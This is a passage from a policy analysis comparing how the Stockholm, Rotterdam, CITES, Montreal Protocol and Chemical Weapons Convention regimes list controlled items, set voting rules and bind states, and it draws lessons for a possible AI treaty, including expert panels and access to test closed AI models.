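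Manufacturers further down a supply chain often do not know which chemicals are in the products they buy. The semiconductor industry told Irish officials that a supplier outside the EU had been late in notifying it about its use of two chemicals under review. Car makers said their suppliers resisted requests for information that the law did not require them to give. A chemical industry association presented a database of plastic additives, using the stabiliser UV-328 as its example. Some of the database's information on the functions of UV-328 came only from industry sources. By then, governments had listed UV-328, learnt of a use in aerospace sealants and reopened the listing to allow that use.

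Xiao observed that data became easier to collect once there was a legal duty to disclose it. However, the committee needs the data before governments impose that duty. Companies have a reason to provide data earlier when they want to keep a use legal, but no comparable reason to volunteer evidence that their products do harm. After the two flame-retardant nominations in 2026, the National Law Review's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention* advised companies to work out whether their data could support a request for an exemption.

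A lack of commercial interest does not guarantee good data either. Nobody sells brominated dioxins, so few people have had a reason to pay for studies of them. The strongest evidence on endosulfan's spread came from independent monitoring that found it in the Arctic, where farmers did not use it. The secretariat had asked members to supply the full text of any new study they cited, which gave the committee some protection against unsupported claims. In 2008 the drafting group would not rely on research that India's member mentioned without providing the papers. China's member complained that the European proposal cited unpublished studies he could not read.

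### Whether industry experts should be members

The Montreal Protocol is the best argument for including industry experts on review committees. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), based on documents and interviews, credits the protocol's technical panels with much of its success. Engineers from different companies compared substitutes and often found that they could replace ozone-depleting chemicals sooner than governments had thought. Their employers also had different interests, since a company with a new refrigerant to sell wanted the panel to say that substitutes worked, while a company that still depended on the old one might want the opposite conclusion.

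That balance broke down over methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to sterilise soil. Brian Gareau attended the protocol's meetings and interviewed participants for *From Precaution to Profit* (2013). He argued that American strawberry growers and their government used technical claims about the lack of good alternatives to keep exemptions going. This case covers only one chemical, and observation and interviews cannot show how much sooner its use would have ended without those claims. But it suggests that a mixed panel works less well when the main users of a chemical are also the main source of information about its alternatives.

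Schäffer, Groh and colleagues (2023), in *Conflicts of Interest in the Assessment of Chemicals, Waste, and Pollution*, reviewed selected cases in which companies had cast doubt on scientific evidence. They rejected the argument that a scientific panel must include industry because industry has the data. They pointed out that companies can hand over data without helping to interpret it, and proposed an independent auditor to enforce conflict-of-interest rules. They chose their examples to illustrate the problem, so the review cannot show how often industry involvement distorts an assessment. But their distinction between supplying evidence and judging it is sound. Industry experts have more to offer on whether a substitute works in a factory than on whether a chemical is harmful enough to control, and treaty bodies can consider those questions separately.

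Schäffer and colleagues were writing about a planned UN panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, whose first full session drew more than 700 people in February 2026. IISD reports that Russia opposed any vote that might go against its nominee for a regional post, so governments had to agree on the rules of procedure first. They failed to, and also argued over whether meetings should be public. The session ended without an agreed agenda. The rules were still in draft when the Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* invited participants to prepare for a second part of the session. An AI treaty that left its committee's voting rule and membership to be settled later would risk the same deadlock.

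### Two expert panels on AI

The UN General Assembly avoided that problem for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by fixing the main rules in the resolution that created it in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General chose the candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The resolution bars UN staff but not people who work for AI developers, though all members must disclose financial and professional interests.

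The panel's mandate is to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military field. It must give governments one report a year for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting was scheduled for Geneva in July 2026. Under the resolution, the reports should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, so the panel has no mandate to recommend that governments control a particular model or capability. A treaty could use the panel's reports as background, much as POPRC uses published research, but another body would have to apply the listing criteria.

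The European Union's AI Act sets up a scientific panel with a narrower job and stricter rules. The European Commission, which opened applications in 2025, selects up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and can alert it to a model that poses serious risks. Experts must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and must publish a declaration of interests.

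Both approaches have drawbacks. Many of the people who have trained or tested a frontier model work for a developer, and may own shares in it. The EU rule excludes them while they have those ties, whereas the UN rule can admit them and relies on disclosure and 39 colleagues to keep one member's interests in check. University researchers may have conflicts too. Ecuador's proposed examples of a conflict included industry grants and papers written with industry scientists, which would apply to many academics who study AI.

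Governments also have interests, as India did in endosulfan. The United States and China have most of the leading AI developers, and officials from either country could oppose a listing for commercial or military reasons without a personal stake to declare, so disclosure forms would not help. A voting rule might, because a two-thirds majority could overrule one or two interested members, as POPRC did in 2008. But the two countries would have to carry out many of the controls, and outvoting their experts would not oblige their governments to cooperate.

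### Testing a model that belongs to its developer

A chemist who distrusts a producer's studies can usually obtain the substance and test it. Researchers can do the same with an open-weight AI model, but the developer of a closed model decides who gets access, whether they can switch off the model's safeguards, and which of its own test results to publish. Outsiders may not even know that the company is using a more capable model internally. Scientists could also find endosulfan in the Arctic without asking its makers, and AI has no equivalent. Some harm from AI will show up in public, but a list meant to prevent serious harm would have to rely heavily on tests done before that harm occurs.

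State testing institutes are one remedy. Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers and has tested models from several developers before release. A review committee could compare such an institute's results with a developer's own. But the British institute relies on agreements with companies and has no general statutory right to examine a model. Other governments might also hesitate to rely on a British or American institute's findings about a foreign company, especially if they could not see the underlying tests.

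The EU's AI Act goes further. The Commission can legally demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, appoint experts from the scientific panel to evaluate the model, and request access for them, including to source code. This comes closer to what POPRC lacks, a way to obtain a producer's information before deciding whether to control the product. These powers depend on European jurisdiction, so a treaty's other parties would need to create similar powers or accept the results of European tests.

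Developers have offered another remedy. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators working inside a company could see models before release, ask the staff who built them about surprising results, and notice tests that the company had run but left out of its published reports. A state institute that receives a finished model for a few weeks would have trouble doing any of that.

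The value of such evaluators to a treaty would depend on the terms of their work. If a company chooses them, pays them and can end the arrangement, they have a reason to avoid conflict with it. They may also have to sign confidentiality agreements. Some secrecy would be justified, since a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help somebody reproduce it. POPRC has a code of practice for confidential information, according to the Stockholm Convention, and an AI committee could receive sensitive findings under a similar code. But the evaluators would need the right to send the committee their findings without the company's permission. Otherwise the committee would have to rely on whatever the developer chose to release, as POPRC did with the endosulfan producers' figures. Companies that made no such pledge would be even harder to assess, so a committee that depended on volunteers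 could end up with the most evidence against the developers that cooperated.

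## Listing by a vote of governments under CITES

POPRC could hold up the brominated dioxins in 2025 because governments normally consider a chemical only after the committee has recommended it. Under CITES, several expert bodies advise on each proposal, but governments vote on it whatever the advice. They can list a species that the experts think does not qualify, or reject one that the experts support.

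### What each appendix requires of trade

Because the permit rules bar imports for mainly commercial purposes, an Appendix I listing ends most commercial trade in wild specimens.

Appendix II lets commercial trade continue under supervision. As with Appendix I, the exporting country's scientific authority must first advise that the export is safe for the species. According to the Centre for International Law's text of the convention, the exporting country's management authority must also be satisfied that nobody broke wildlife law to obtain the specimen. The scientific authority must monitor exports and advise limits before the species declines far enough to qualify for Appendix I. The importing country needs only to see the export permit. The system therefore depends heavily on the exporting country, which may profit from the trade and may not know how many of the animals are left.

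Governments can tighten an Appendix II entry by adding an annotation. In 2025 they set a zero export quota for commercial trade in wild-caught giant guitarfishes and wedgefishes, two groups of rays. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Canada, Japan and China objected that this effectively put the guitarfishes in Appendix I.

A state can list in Appendix III any species that its own laws protect, at any time, by sending the secretariat the species' name and copies of those laws. The listing takes effect 90 days after the secretariat informs the other parties. The export permits don't require a finding that the trade is safe for the species, but they create a record of trade that a state can use as evidence for a later proposal. The *CITES Amendment Proposal Checklist* suggests considering an Appendix III listing where trade data are lacking. In 2025 the European Union recommended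 such a listing to the Dominican Republic for two lizards that resemble a species the conference was adding to Appendix I.

### The criteria, and species listed because they look alike

The treaty reserves Appendix I for species "threatened with extinction" but does not define the phrase. The parties adopted criteria in 1976 and judged them inadequate in 1992, according to *CITES Criteria for Amendment of Appendices I and II*, a 2001 reprint by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. In 1994 the parties replaced the criteria with Resolution Conf. 9.24, which they have amended several times since.

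Under the CITES resolution *Criteria for amendment of Appendices I and II*, a species affected by trade can enter Appendix I if its wild population is small, its range is restricted or its numbers have fallen markedly. For most commercially fished species, the guideline for a marked fall is a drop to 5–20 per cent of the original population, with the higher figures for species that reproduce slowly. A species can enter Appendix II by meeting either of two criteria. Criterion A covers species that would soon qualify for Appendix I unless states regulated the trade. Criterion B covers species that harvesting could reduce so far that continued harvesting or other pressures might threaten their survival. The resolution also endorses precaution where the evidence is uncertain.

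These criteria have less legal force than the Stockholm Convention's, which are in an annex to the treaty. *Assessment of Species Conservation Action Plans for Wildlife Crime Control* explains that CITES resolutions interpret the convention and are not binding. A species that fails the criteria still goes on the list if two thirds of the voting governments support listing it.

Governments can also list a species in Appendix II because it resembles a listed one, if an enforcement officer is unlikely to be able to tell the two apart in the form in which people trade them. A customs officer may see only a dried fin, for example, rather than a whole shark. The drawback is that traders need permits for species that may be thriving. The marine proposals in 2025 covered 48 species in their own right and another 52 as look-alikes, according to slides by Friedman (2025), the FAO official who convened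 the agency's expert panel.

Governments disagree about how to apply the look-alike test. In Samarkand, Britain proposed that the secretariat study the question. Opponents said the work would take up scarce staff time. An amended version received 79 votes in favour and 40 against, one vote short of a two-thirds majority.

### From submission to the final vote

In the 150 days between the deadline for proposals and the conference, the secretariat consults the other parties, including the countries where the species lives (the range states). It must circulate their responses at least 30 days before the conference. For marine species, it also consults the intergovernmental bodies that deal with those species.

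FAO convenes a panel to assess proposals for commercially exploited marine and freshwater species. In July 2025, 39 specialists met in Bangkok and Rome, some of them by video, to judge eleven proposals against the criteria (FAO, 2025). The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which compiles the Red List of threatened species, works with TRAFFIC, an organisation that monitors wildlife trade, to publish analyses of all the proposals. TRAFFIC describes the analyses as impartial information to help governments prepare. The secretariat also makes recommendations, and some governments get further advice at home. Norway's scientific committee, for example, published *Assessment of listing proposals submitted for CITES CoP20* (de Boer, Blaalid and colleagues, 2025) six weeks before the conference.

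The FAO panel complained that this timetable left it little time to assess the latest data or consult national experts, and that many fisheries authorities and coastal communities never heard about the proposals. Five years earlier, *Informing CITES Parties* (Friedman, Braccini and colleagues, 2020) had reviewed the process and reported suggestions for a longer assessment period and a chance to refute evidence before the vote.

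At the conference, delegates debate the listing proposals in a body called Committee I, which any party can attend. They can amend a proposal, for example by narrowing it or delaying its start. If they cannot agree, they vote, and the proposal needs a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. The full conference, or plenary, then confirms the committee's recommendation or reopens the debate. Governments can also amend the appendices by post between conferences. A postal proposal passes unless someone objects, in which case the parties vote by post and at least half of them must take part.

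A party that files a reservation during the 90 days after the conference counts as a non-member for trade in that species until it withdraws the reservation. Members that accepted the listing must still ask its exporters for documents comparable to CITES permits. A reservation is most useful for trade with non-members and with other states that have filed one.

### Gulper sharks, eels and guggul

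The Samarkand conference adopted 39 of its 50 proposals and rejected 11, based on a count of the outcomes reported in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Some of the 39 relaxed controls or moved species between appendices.

Britain proposed adding gulper sharks, a deep-water family, to Appendix II. It named two species as needing protection and included the rest of the family as look-alikes. The FAO panel found insufficient evidence that the two species had declined. Indonesia, Japan and Kyrgyzstan warned of harm to small-scale fisheries. Committee I nevertheless adopted the proposal by 113 votes to 19, with 6 abstentions, after Britain offered to delay the controls by 18 months.

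The European Union's eel proposal had almost the same form. It named the Japanese and American eels, added the rest of the genus as look-alikes and included the same delay. The FAO panel again found that the species did not meet the criteria. This time the committee rejected the proposal by 100 votes to 35, with 8 abstentions.

The EU argued that officers could not distinguish eel species, especially young ones. Opponents replied that rapid identification tests were available, that some unlisted eel populations were healthy and that people's livelihoods depended on them. The tests were a good answer to the look-alike argument, if border posts could afford and use them. Commercial interests probably mattered too, since eels support a large food trade. But both votes were by secret ballot, so nobody can identify the governments that voted to list the sharks but not the eels and ask for their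 reasons.

The EU proposed adding guggul, a shrub whose resin people use in incense and traditional medicine, to Appendix II. Pakistan, where the shrub grows, reported that overharvesting was reducing the wild population. India wanted an updated population survey, and Oman said the plant was not under threat there. Other delegations worried about enforcement and about disrupting legal trade in resins. Britain suggested excluding some finished products, but India and Oman opposed setting up a group to draft the wording. The committee rejected the proposal, but the plenary later passed it.

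On the last day Pakistan reopened the debate with an amendment that covered extracts, gums and resins but excluded finished products packaged for retail sale. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 5 December 2025* (2025), this vote was also secret. The result was 79 in favour and 39 against, with 15 abstentions. The guggul proposal needed exactly 79 votes, so it would have failed if one abstaining government had voted against it. The amendment made the listing easier to enforce and less costly for people who sell finished products. These changes evidently won enough votes, even though they did not answer India's request for a new survey.

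### How far the votes followed expert advice

Governments' decisions on the marine proposals can be compared directly with FAO's advice, because FAO gave a clear verdict on each proposal. Governments decided ten of the eleven, and South Africa withdrew the other, on abalone.

| Proposal | Change sought | Criteria met, according to FAO panel | Committee vote (for–against–abstaining) | Final outcome |
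|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oceanic whitetip shark | Move to Appendix I | No | 110–22–6 | Adopted |
| School shark and smoothhounds | Add to Appendix II | No | No count reported | Adopted |
| Manta and devil rays | Move to Appendix I | No | No count; a narrower version failed 17–108–10 | Adopted |
| Whale shark | Move to Appendix I | No | Consensus | Adopted |
| Giant guitarfishes | Zero export quota | No | 105–23–7 | Adopted |
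| Wedgefishes | Zero export quota | No | 118–20–2 | Adopted |
| Gulper sharks | Add to Appendix II | No | 113–19–6 | Adopted |
| Eels | Add to Appendix II | No | 35–100–8 | Rejected |
| Six sea cucumbers | Add to Appendix II | No | 50–76–9 | Rejected again in plenary, 59–72–8 |
| Golden sandfish, a sea cucumber | Add to Appendix II | Yes | Consensus | Adopted |

The outcome matched the panel's verdict in three of the ten cases. The other seven all involved sharks or rays, and each time governments adopted controls that the panel thought the criteria did not support.

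They had expert support, however. Friedman calculated that the secretariat's preliminary advice favoured three of the eleven proposals (27 per cent), and he read the IUCN/TRAFFIC analyses as favouring ten (91 per cent). The same pattern held from 2004 to 2022, when FAO found that 51 per cent of marine proposals met the criteria, the secretariat recommended 78 per cent, and by his reading IUCN and TRAFFIC favoured 94 per cent. The IUCN and TRAFFIC figures need some caution because he inferred their positions and works for FAO, which disagrees with them.

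The advisers disagree partly because they read the criteria differently. FAO applies the numerical guidelines on population decline to both tests for Appendix II. CITES later explained that the secretariat's advice diverged from FAO's in 2007 because the secretariat read a key part of the resolution differently. The convention's Animals Committee concluded in 2012 that it could not favour one approach over another, so governments have to choose between them.

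The panel also had stronger criticisms of the evidence. The proposal on school sharks cited a median global decline of 88 per cent over three generations, or 79 years, from an IUCN assessment. When the panel used only the last ten years of data, it found no evidence that the global decline was continuing. CITES may need to treat a population that crashed decades ago and has since stabilised differently from one that is still falling. The proposal on manta and devil rays claimed declines of 85 to 99 per cent, based partly on sightings by Peruvian fishing boats from a peak year to 2014, the lowest year. With all the data up to 2016, the same method would have shown a 76 per cent increase for one of the species. The claimed decline therefore depended on the choice of final year, although the increase does not prove that the species was recovering.

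For the manta rays, guitarfishes, wedgefishes and gulper sharks, the panel said that the evidence of decline was insufficient, not that the animals were safe. A government that took the precautionary language of Resolution Conf. 9.24 seriously could accept the panel's assessment of the data and still vote for a listing. Japan, which spoke against all seven shark and ray proposals, had helped pay for the panel's meeting. The panel was unanimous, and nothing in the report suggests that the money affected its findings, but a government that distrusted the advice could cite the funding.

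### Governments as judges of the evidence

Voting allows CITES to act despite determined opposition. Twenty-two governments voted against moving the oceanic whitetip shark to Appendix I, and it moved anyway.

The two-thirds rule still lets a large minority of governments block a listing. *The role of CITES in the conservation of marine fishes* notes that after the first conference in 1976 the parties added no marine fish until 2002, when they agreed to list seahorses. Most marine fish proposals that failed in committee had won at least a simple majority, according to a later analysis published by CITES. Governments have also rejected proposals that experts supported. In 2025 they rejected the proposals to list eels and sea cucumbers. By Friedman's reading, IUCN and TRAFFIC supported all but one of that year's marine proposals, so they must have supported at least one of those two.

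Open debate can bring in evidence that the experts missed. Tajikistan proposed the striped hyena for Appendix I, but the committee vote of 75 to 47 fell short of the required two thirds, largely because delegates considered the science in the IUCN/TRAFFIC analysis insufficient. Some of the evidence of decline existed only in Russian. After more delegates had examined this evidence, the plenary agreed by consensus to put the hyena in Appendix II. A South American tarantula also failed in committee, then entered Appendix II once its supporters dropped 14 look-alikes from the proposal. Britain, Japan, Monaco and Canada accepted that listing as a compromise, though they said the spider still did not meet the biological criteria.

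The fishing industry considers such decisions political. Its international coalition, ICFA, told World Fishing that CITES was breaking a promise, made in a 2006 agreement, to respect FAO's expertise. As FAO describes the agreement, the secretariat must take the panel's review into account when it makes its recommendations, but governments remain free to vote as they like. The complaint therefore goes too far if it means that governments must follow the panel.

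In *Think Before You Act*, Cooney, Challender and colleagues criticise the criteria themselves, arguing that CITES does not require or even allow governments to consider whether a listing would help the species. They want a formal mechanism for doing so. They are right that no stage of the procedure resembles POPRC's evaluation of controls. But they overstate the prohibition, since Resolution Conf. 9.24 mentions socio-economic factors, and delegates cited fishing livelihoods as an objection to both the gulper shark and eel proposals. Because no body has to examine such claims systematically before the vote, governments hear them mainly from delegations with a stake in the outcome.

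Governments also do not have to explain their votes. The EU knows that 100 governments voted against its eel proposal, but not how many would have voted differently given better evidence of decline. When POPRC rejects a chemical, by contrast, the state that proposed it can read the committee's reasons and return with better data.

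## How a listing decision becomes binding on states

A two-thirds vote at a CITES conference can impose permit rules on governments that voted against them. States normally take on treaty duties only by agreeing to them, and no general rule of international law lets a majority bind the rest. CITES members can bind one another because they agreed to this when they joined. A state that ratifies a treaty of this kind accepts both the duties in the text and the procedure for extending them to new items, before anyone knows what those items will be.

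Treaties differ in how far members agree in advance to be bound by new listings. Under an opt-out rule, a listing binds every state that does not object within a set time. Under an opt-in rule, a listing binds only the states that formally accept it. A few treaties let a majority bind all members, with no right to object afterwards. Where a treaty requires consensus, a listing can also bind all members, but any one of them can block it.

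### Opting out and opting in under the Stockholm Convention

Most members of the Stockholm Convention are bound by a new listing unless they opt out. The secretariat must circulate a proposed listing at least six months before the Conference of the Parties meets. If the parties cannot reach consensus and vote instead, the listing needs three-quarters of the votes cast for or against. Abstentions are not counted, so a listing with 90 votes in favour, 30 against and 60 abstentions would just pass.

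The listing takes effect a year after the UN Secretary-General's formal notice, except for parties that have said in writing by then that they cannot accept it. They do not have to give reasons. A party can withdraw its objection at any time, and the listing then applies to it.

The notice goes out some months after the meeting, so the whole step takes longer than a year. The COP adopted seven sets of amendments from 2009 to 2022, and the dates in the UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024) show that they took effect 15 to 20 months later. An amendment to the body of the convention cannot take effect until three quarters of the parties, or 140 of the present 186, have ratified it.

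Under Article 25, a state can also declare, but only when it joins, that no addition to the annexes will apply to it until it ratifies that addition. The UN's official record of the convention lists 18 states with such a declaration, including China, India, Russia, South Korea, Canada and Australia. Spain, Estonia and Slovakia made one and later withdrew it.

Several of these states have accepted listings late, selectively or not at all. China ratified the 2009 additions in December 2013 and the 2017 additions only in March 2023. India took until December 2020 to accept five of the nine listing decisions from 2009. There is no record that India has accepted the 2011 listing of the insecticide endosulfan, which its committee members had opposed, or that Australia has accepted any addition. These gaps do not prove that production continues, because a government may still ban a chemical under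 its own law, but they leave some of the world's largest chemical producers free to decide case by case.

A country that does not accept a listing can face trade restrictions. Parties must treat it as a non-member for that chemical. While any exemption remains in force, they can export the chemical there only if the importing state certifies each year how it will use the chemical and commits to limiting releases. Once the exemptions have ended, they can export it only for disposal. These restrictions have little effect on a state that makes the chemical for its own market.

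Parties have mostly opted out to gain time. In 2014 the EU gave notice that the listing of HBCDD, a flame retardant in building insulation, temporarily conflicted with its own law. It withdrew the notice in April 2016. The European Commission (2003) had foreseen such cases before the EU joined, and proposed that the EU be required to opt out whenever its law was not ready within the year. Japan opted out of the listing of PFOA, a widely used industrial chemical, in 2020 and accepted it in February 2025. Every party that opted out of a listing made before 2022 has since withdrawn its notice.

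The plastic additive UV-328 led to more opt-outs than any other chemical. The United Nations received notices from Singapore, Britain, Thailand, Norway, Ethiopia and the EU between December 2024 and February 2025. POPRC had expected aircraft makers to switch to alternatives before the listing took effect, but many countries were still waiting for aircraft that contained UV-328. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, several parties opted out because accepting these aircraft might have put them in breach of the treaty. The opt-outs protected governments from a mistake in the listing until the COP corrected it in May 2025 by adding an exemption for aircraft.

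### Chrysotile asbestos and the Rotterdam Convention

Additions to the Rotterdam Convention's Annex III need consensus and then bind every party. When the parties listed the pesticide carbosulfan in May 2025, their decision made the listing effective "for all Parties" on 22 October, less than six months later. Parties cannot opt out, so a government that opposes a listing has to block it at the meeting.

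A few governments have blocked the listing of chrysotile, or white asbestos, for two decades. Chrysotile causes lung cancer, and the parties agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria. That made it eligible for listing but did not oblige any government to accept the listing. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam were among those that objected in 2011. Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances* names Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Syria as objectors at another conference. Six governments opposed the listing in 2025, and the COP moved it to the agenda of its next meeting, which Down To Earth (2026) expects in Panama City in April 2027.

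The 2025 COP listed two of the ten chemicals before it, carbosulfan and a concentrated form of the pesticide fenthion, both after about ten years of delay. Some of the governments that blocked the others disputed the findings. Argentina, Ecuador and Guatemala, for example, denied that the weedkiller paraquat and the fungicide iprodione met the criteria.

Others were worried about trade. Several developing countries wanted to limit the use of Annex III by private certification schemes for farm products. They said these schemes treated a listing as grounds for banning a pesticide. Observers replied that the major schemes already classed the disputed chemicals as hazardous. If so, blocking a listing does little to protect exporters.

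Chlorpyrifos came before both the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions during the same fortnight in Geneva. On 4 May the Stockholm parties listed it in Annex A, for elimination. Four days later the Rotterdam parties, who are largely the same governments, gave up on listing it, although that listing would have required only information sharing and consent. Russia opposed the Rotterdam listing, saying that chlorpyrifos did not meet the criteria, and could have avoided being bound by it only by blocking it. Russia has an opt-in declaration under the Stockholm Convention, so the stricter listing there will not bind it unless it ratifies. The long list of exemptions in the Stockholm decision must also have helped that listing pass.

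### Attempts to let the Rotterdam parties vote

The COP's rules of procedure contain a voting clause in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed on. At the joint conferences in 2023, Canada and Colombia supported removing such brackets, the EU wanted the option of a three-quarters vote, and China thought other issues were more urgent, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023). The Rotterdam parties postponed the question again in 2025. Removing the brackets would not be enough to list chrysotile, because the convention itself requires consensus to amend Annex III and rules of procedure cannot override the convention.

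Australia and Switzerland led a more direct attempt in 2023, when the COP listed only one of seven recommended chemicals. They proposed a new Annex VIII for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the COP could not agree to list. Parties could have added a chemical to it by a three-quarters vote, according to a Rotterdam Convention brochure on the proposal (2023). The amendment would have bound only the states that ratified it, and would have taken effect only after three quarters of all parties had done so. Annex III would have kept its consensus rule, as the ITUC, an international federation of trade unions, pointed out in an open letter.

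Adopting the amendment also required three quarters of the votes. Nigeria called for a vote, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life* reports that delegates were divided. An American observer warned that opposition was substantial and that the proposal would set a troubling precedent (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023). The proposal narrowly failed. OHS Reps' *Global*, a report on an Australian union website, counts 92 votes in favour and 32 against. On those figures, the proposal would have passed if one government had changed sides, but the website inconsistently puts the shortfall at seven votes.

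If that count is right, 32 governments voted against a procedure that none of them would have had to join. They may have feared that a listing in any annex would deter buyers of a chemical, which declining to ratify would not have prevented. The annex's practical value was also doubtful, because Russia and Kazakhstan, which mine and export chrysotile, would presumably have stayed out and had no duty to respect importers' decisions about it. Importing countries that ratified would still have received an official account of chrysotile's risks.

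In 2025, Kazakhstan made the opposite kind of proposal. It wanted the COP to close any agenda item that the parties had failed to complete after three ordinary meetings, which could have permanently ended the discussion of chrysotile. Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate.

### Majority decisions under the Montreal Protocol

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to impose stricter limits on one another, but only for chemicals that the protocol already covers. If consensus fails, such a change, called an adjustment, needs the support of two thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. It takes effect for every party six months after formal notice, and no party can opt out. In 2007 the parties used an adjustment to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, by ten years.

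To add a new chemical, the parties have to amend the protocol, and the amendment binds only the states that ratify it. They did this for HFCs, which had replaced many ozone-depleting refrigerants but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in Kigali in October 2016 to cut HFCs, and the amendment came into force in January 2019. China and India ratified it in 2021 and the United States in 2022.

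A cautious government can accept this arrangement because it knows from the start which chemicals a majority could restrict further, and can estimate the cost of phasing them out completely. It could not estimate the cost if the majority could also add new chemicals, some of which might not have been invented yet.

### What each rule costs

| Treaty and type of change | Decision rule | Time to legal effect | What an unwilling state can do |
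|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention, new chemical | Consensus, or three quarters of those voting | One year after formal notice | Opt out within the year; opt-in states can decline to ratify |
| CITES, Appendix I or II | Two thirds of those voting | 90 days after the conference | File a reservation within the 90 days |
| 1998 POPs Protocol (Europe and North America), new procedure | Consensus | One year after formal notice | Block the decision, or opt out within the year |
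| Chemical Weapons Convention, schedules | Approved if no state objects to the Executive Council's recommendation; otherwise the full conference decides | Normally 180 days after notice | Object, which sends the change to the conference; no opt-out |
| 1961 narcotics convention | Majority of those voting in the Commission on Narcotic Drugs | When the state receives the notice | Ask a higher UN body to review the decision |
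| 1971 psychotropics convention | Two thirds of the Commission's members | 180 days after notice | Ask for a review, or refuse some of the controls |
| Rotterdam Convention, Annex III | Consensus | Date set in the decision | Block the decision; no opt-out |
| Montreal Protocol, stricter limits | Consensus, or two thirds with both majorities | Six months after notice | Leave the treaty |
| Montreal Protocol, new chemical | Consensus or two-thirds vote, then ratification | Just over two years for HFCs | Decline to ratify |

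States are less willing to accept a listing procedure the more firmly it can bind them against their will. China, India and Russia joined the Stockholm Convention but kept the right to approve each new chemical. Members of the 1998 POPs Protocol, a regional treaty on the same kinds of pollutant, agreed on an opt-out procedure for additions, but the amendment still requires consensus and applies only to parties that accept it (UK government, 2024). In the UN climate talks, a group of petrochemical-rich countries had the voting rules put in brackets, which mark text as not agreed, in 1991, and Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* reports that they are still there.

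An opt-out usually does less damage than a veto because the other parties still get their listing. A state that blocks consensus denies the listing to everyone, including importing countries that only want information. But an opt-out fails when the state that opts out is the main source of the danger. An AI treaty would face this problem from the start with the United States and China. They might refuse to join without the right to opt out, but if both used it, a listing might bind only countries with nothing to control.

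The Montreal Protocol is the main evidence that a treaty can bind states to decisions they oppose and still attract members, since every UN member belongs to it. But its parties limited majority decisions to chemicals they had already agreed to control, and gave rich countries and poor countries each a veto as a group. They also restricted trade with non-members and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for compliance. The Rotterdam Convention has neither the trade restrictions nor a comparable fund, so its members would have less reason to accept majority decisions.

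## Lists backed by a general prohibition in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans every chemical weapon, whatever chemical is in it. Its three schedules determine which chemicals states must declare, open to inspection and restrict in trade. If the chemical in a new weapon is not yet on the schedules, the weapon is still illegal, but inspectors have no routine way of looking for it. Under the Stockholm Convention, by contrast, the ban does not cover a pollutant until governments list it.

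### The ban on unlisted chemicals

Article II defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making a toxic chemical) counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a purpose the treaty allows and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

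Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules, and a waterworks can legally keep tonnes of it, but the same chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon. The wording about types and quantities gives inspectors something to measure. A defence laboratory could explain a few grams of nerve agent as material for testing gas masks, but not several tonnes.

The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the *Annex on Chemicals* of the OPCW, the organisation that runs the treaty's inspections. The OPCW uses the schedules to decide where to apply its verification measures.

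### What the schedules trigger

The annex sets out factors for governments to consider when they place a chemical on a schedule. Unlike the Stockholm screening criteria, these factors are not tests that a chemical must pass one by one. The quantities and trade rules below come mainly from the treaty's Verification Annex.

| Schedule | Reasons for listing | Peaceful use | Main thresholds | Trade |
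|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A history as a weapon, or a high risk because of its toxicity, its similarity to a listed chemical or its role in the last step of making one | Little or none | One tonne for all of a state's Schedule 1 chemicals together; no declaration for laboratories that make under 100 grams a year for research or medicine | Only between members, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
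| 2 | A significant risk because of its toxicity or its importance as a precursor | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Sites declare above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Only between members |
| 3 | A history as a weapon, or a risk because of its toxicity or its importance as a precursor | Often in large commercial quantities | Sites declare above 30 tonnes a year; inspections start above 200 tonnes | Non-members must certify the end use |

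The thresholds keep most small users out of the system. A British site must declare its plans for a Schedule 3 chemical only if it expects to produce more than 30 tonnes in the coming year, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), guidance from UKNA, the national authority for the treaty.

The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are much stricter. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that a state must give the OPCW a detailed description of any small-scale facility where it makes these chemicals, declare each year's planned activities in advance and admit inspectors.

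### The Article XV timetable

The body of the treaty is very hard to amend. A majority of all members must vote in favour, none may vote against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment. For the schedules, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* provides a simpler procedure:

1. A member sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate its consequences for the treaty.
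2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, must recommend that the members adopt or reject the proposal within 90 days of receiving it.
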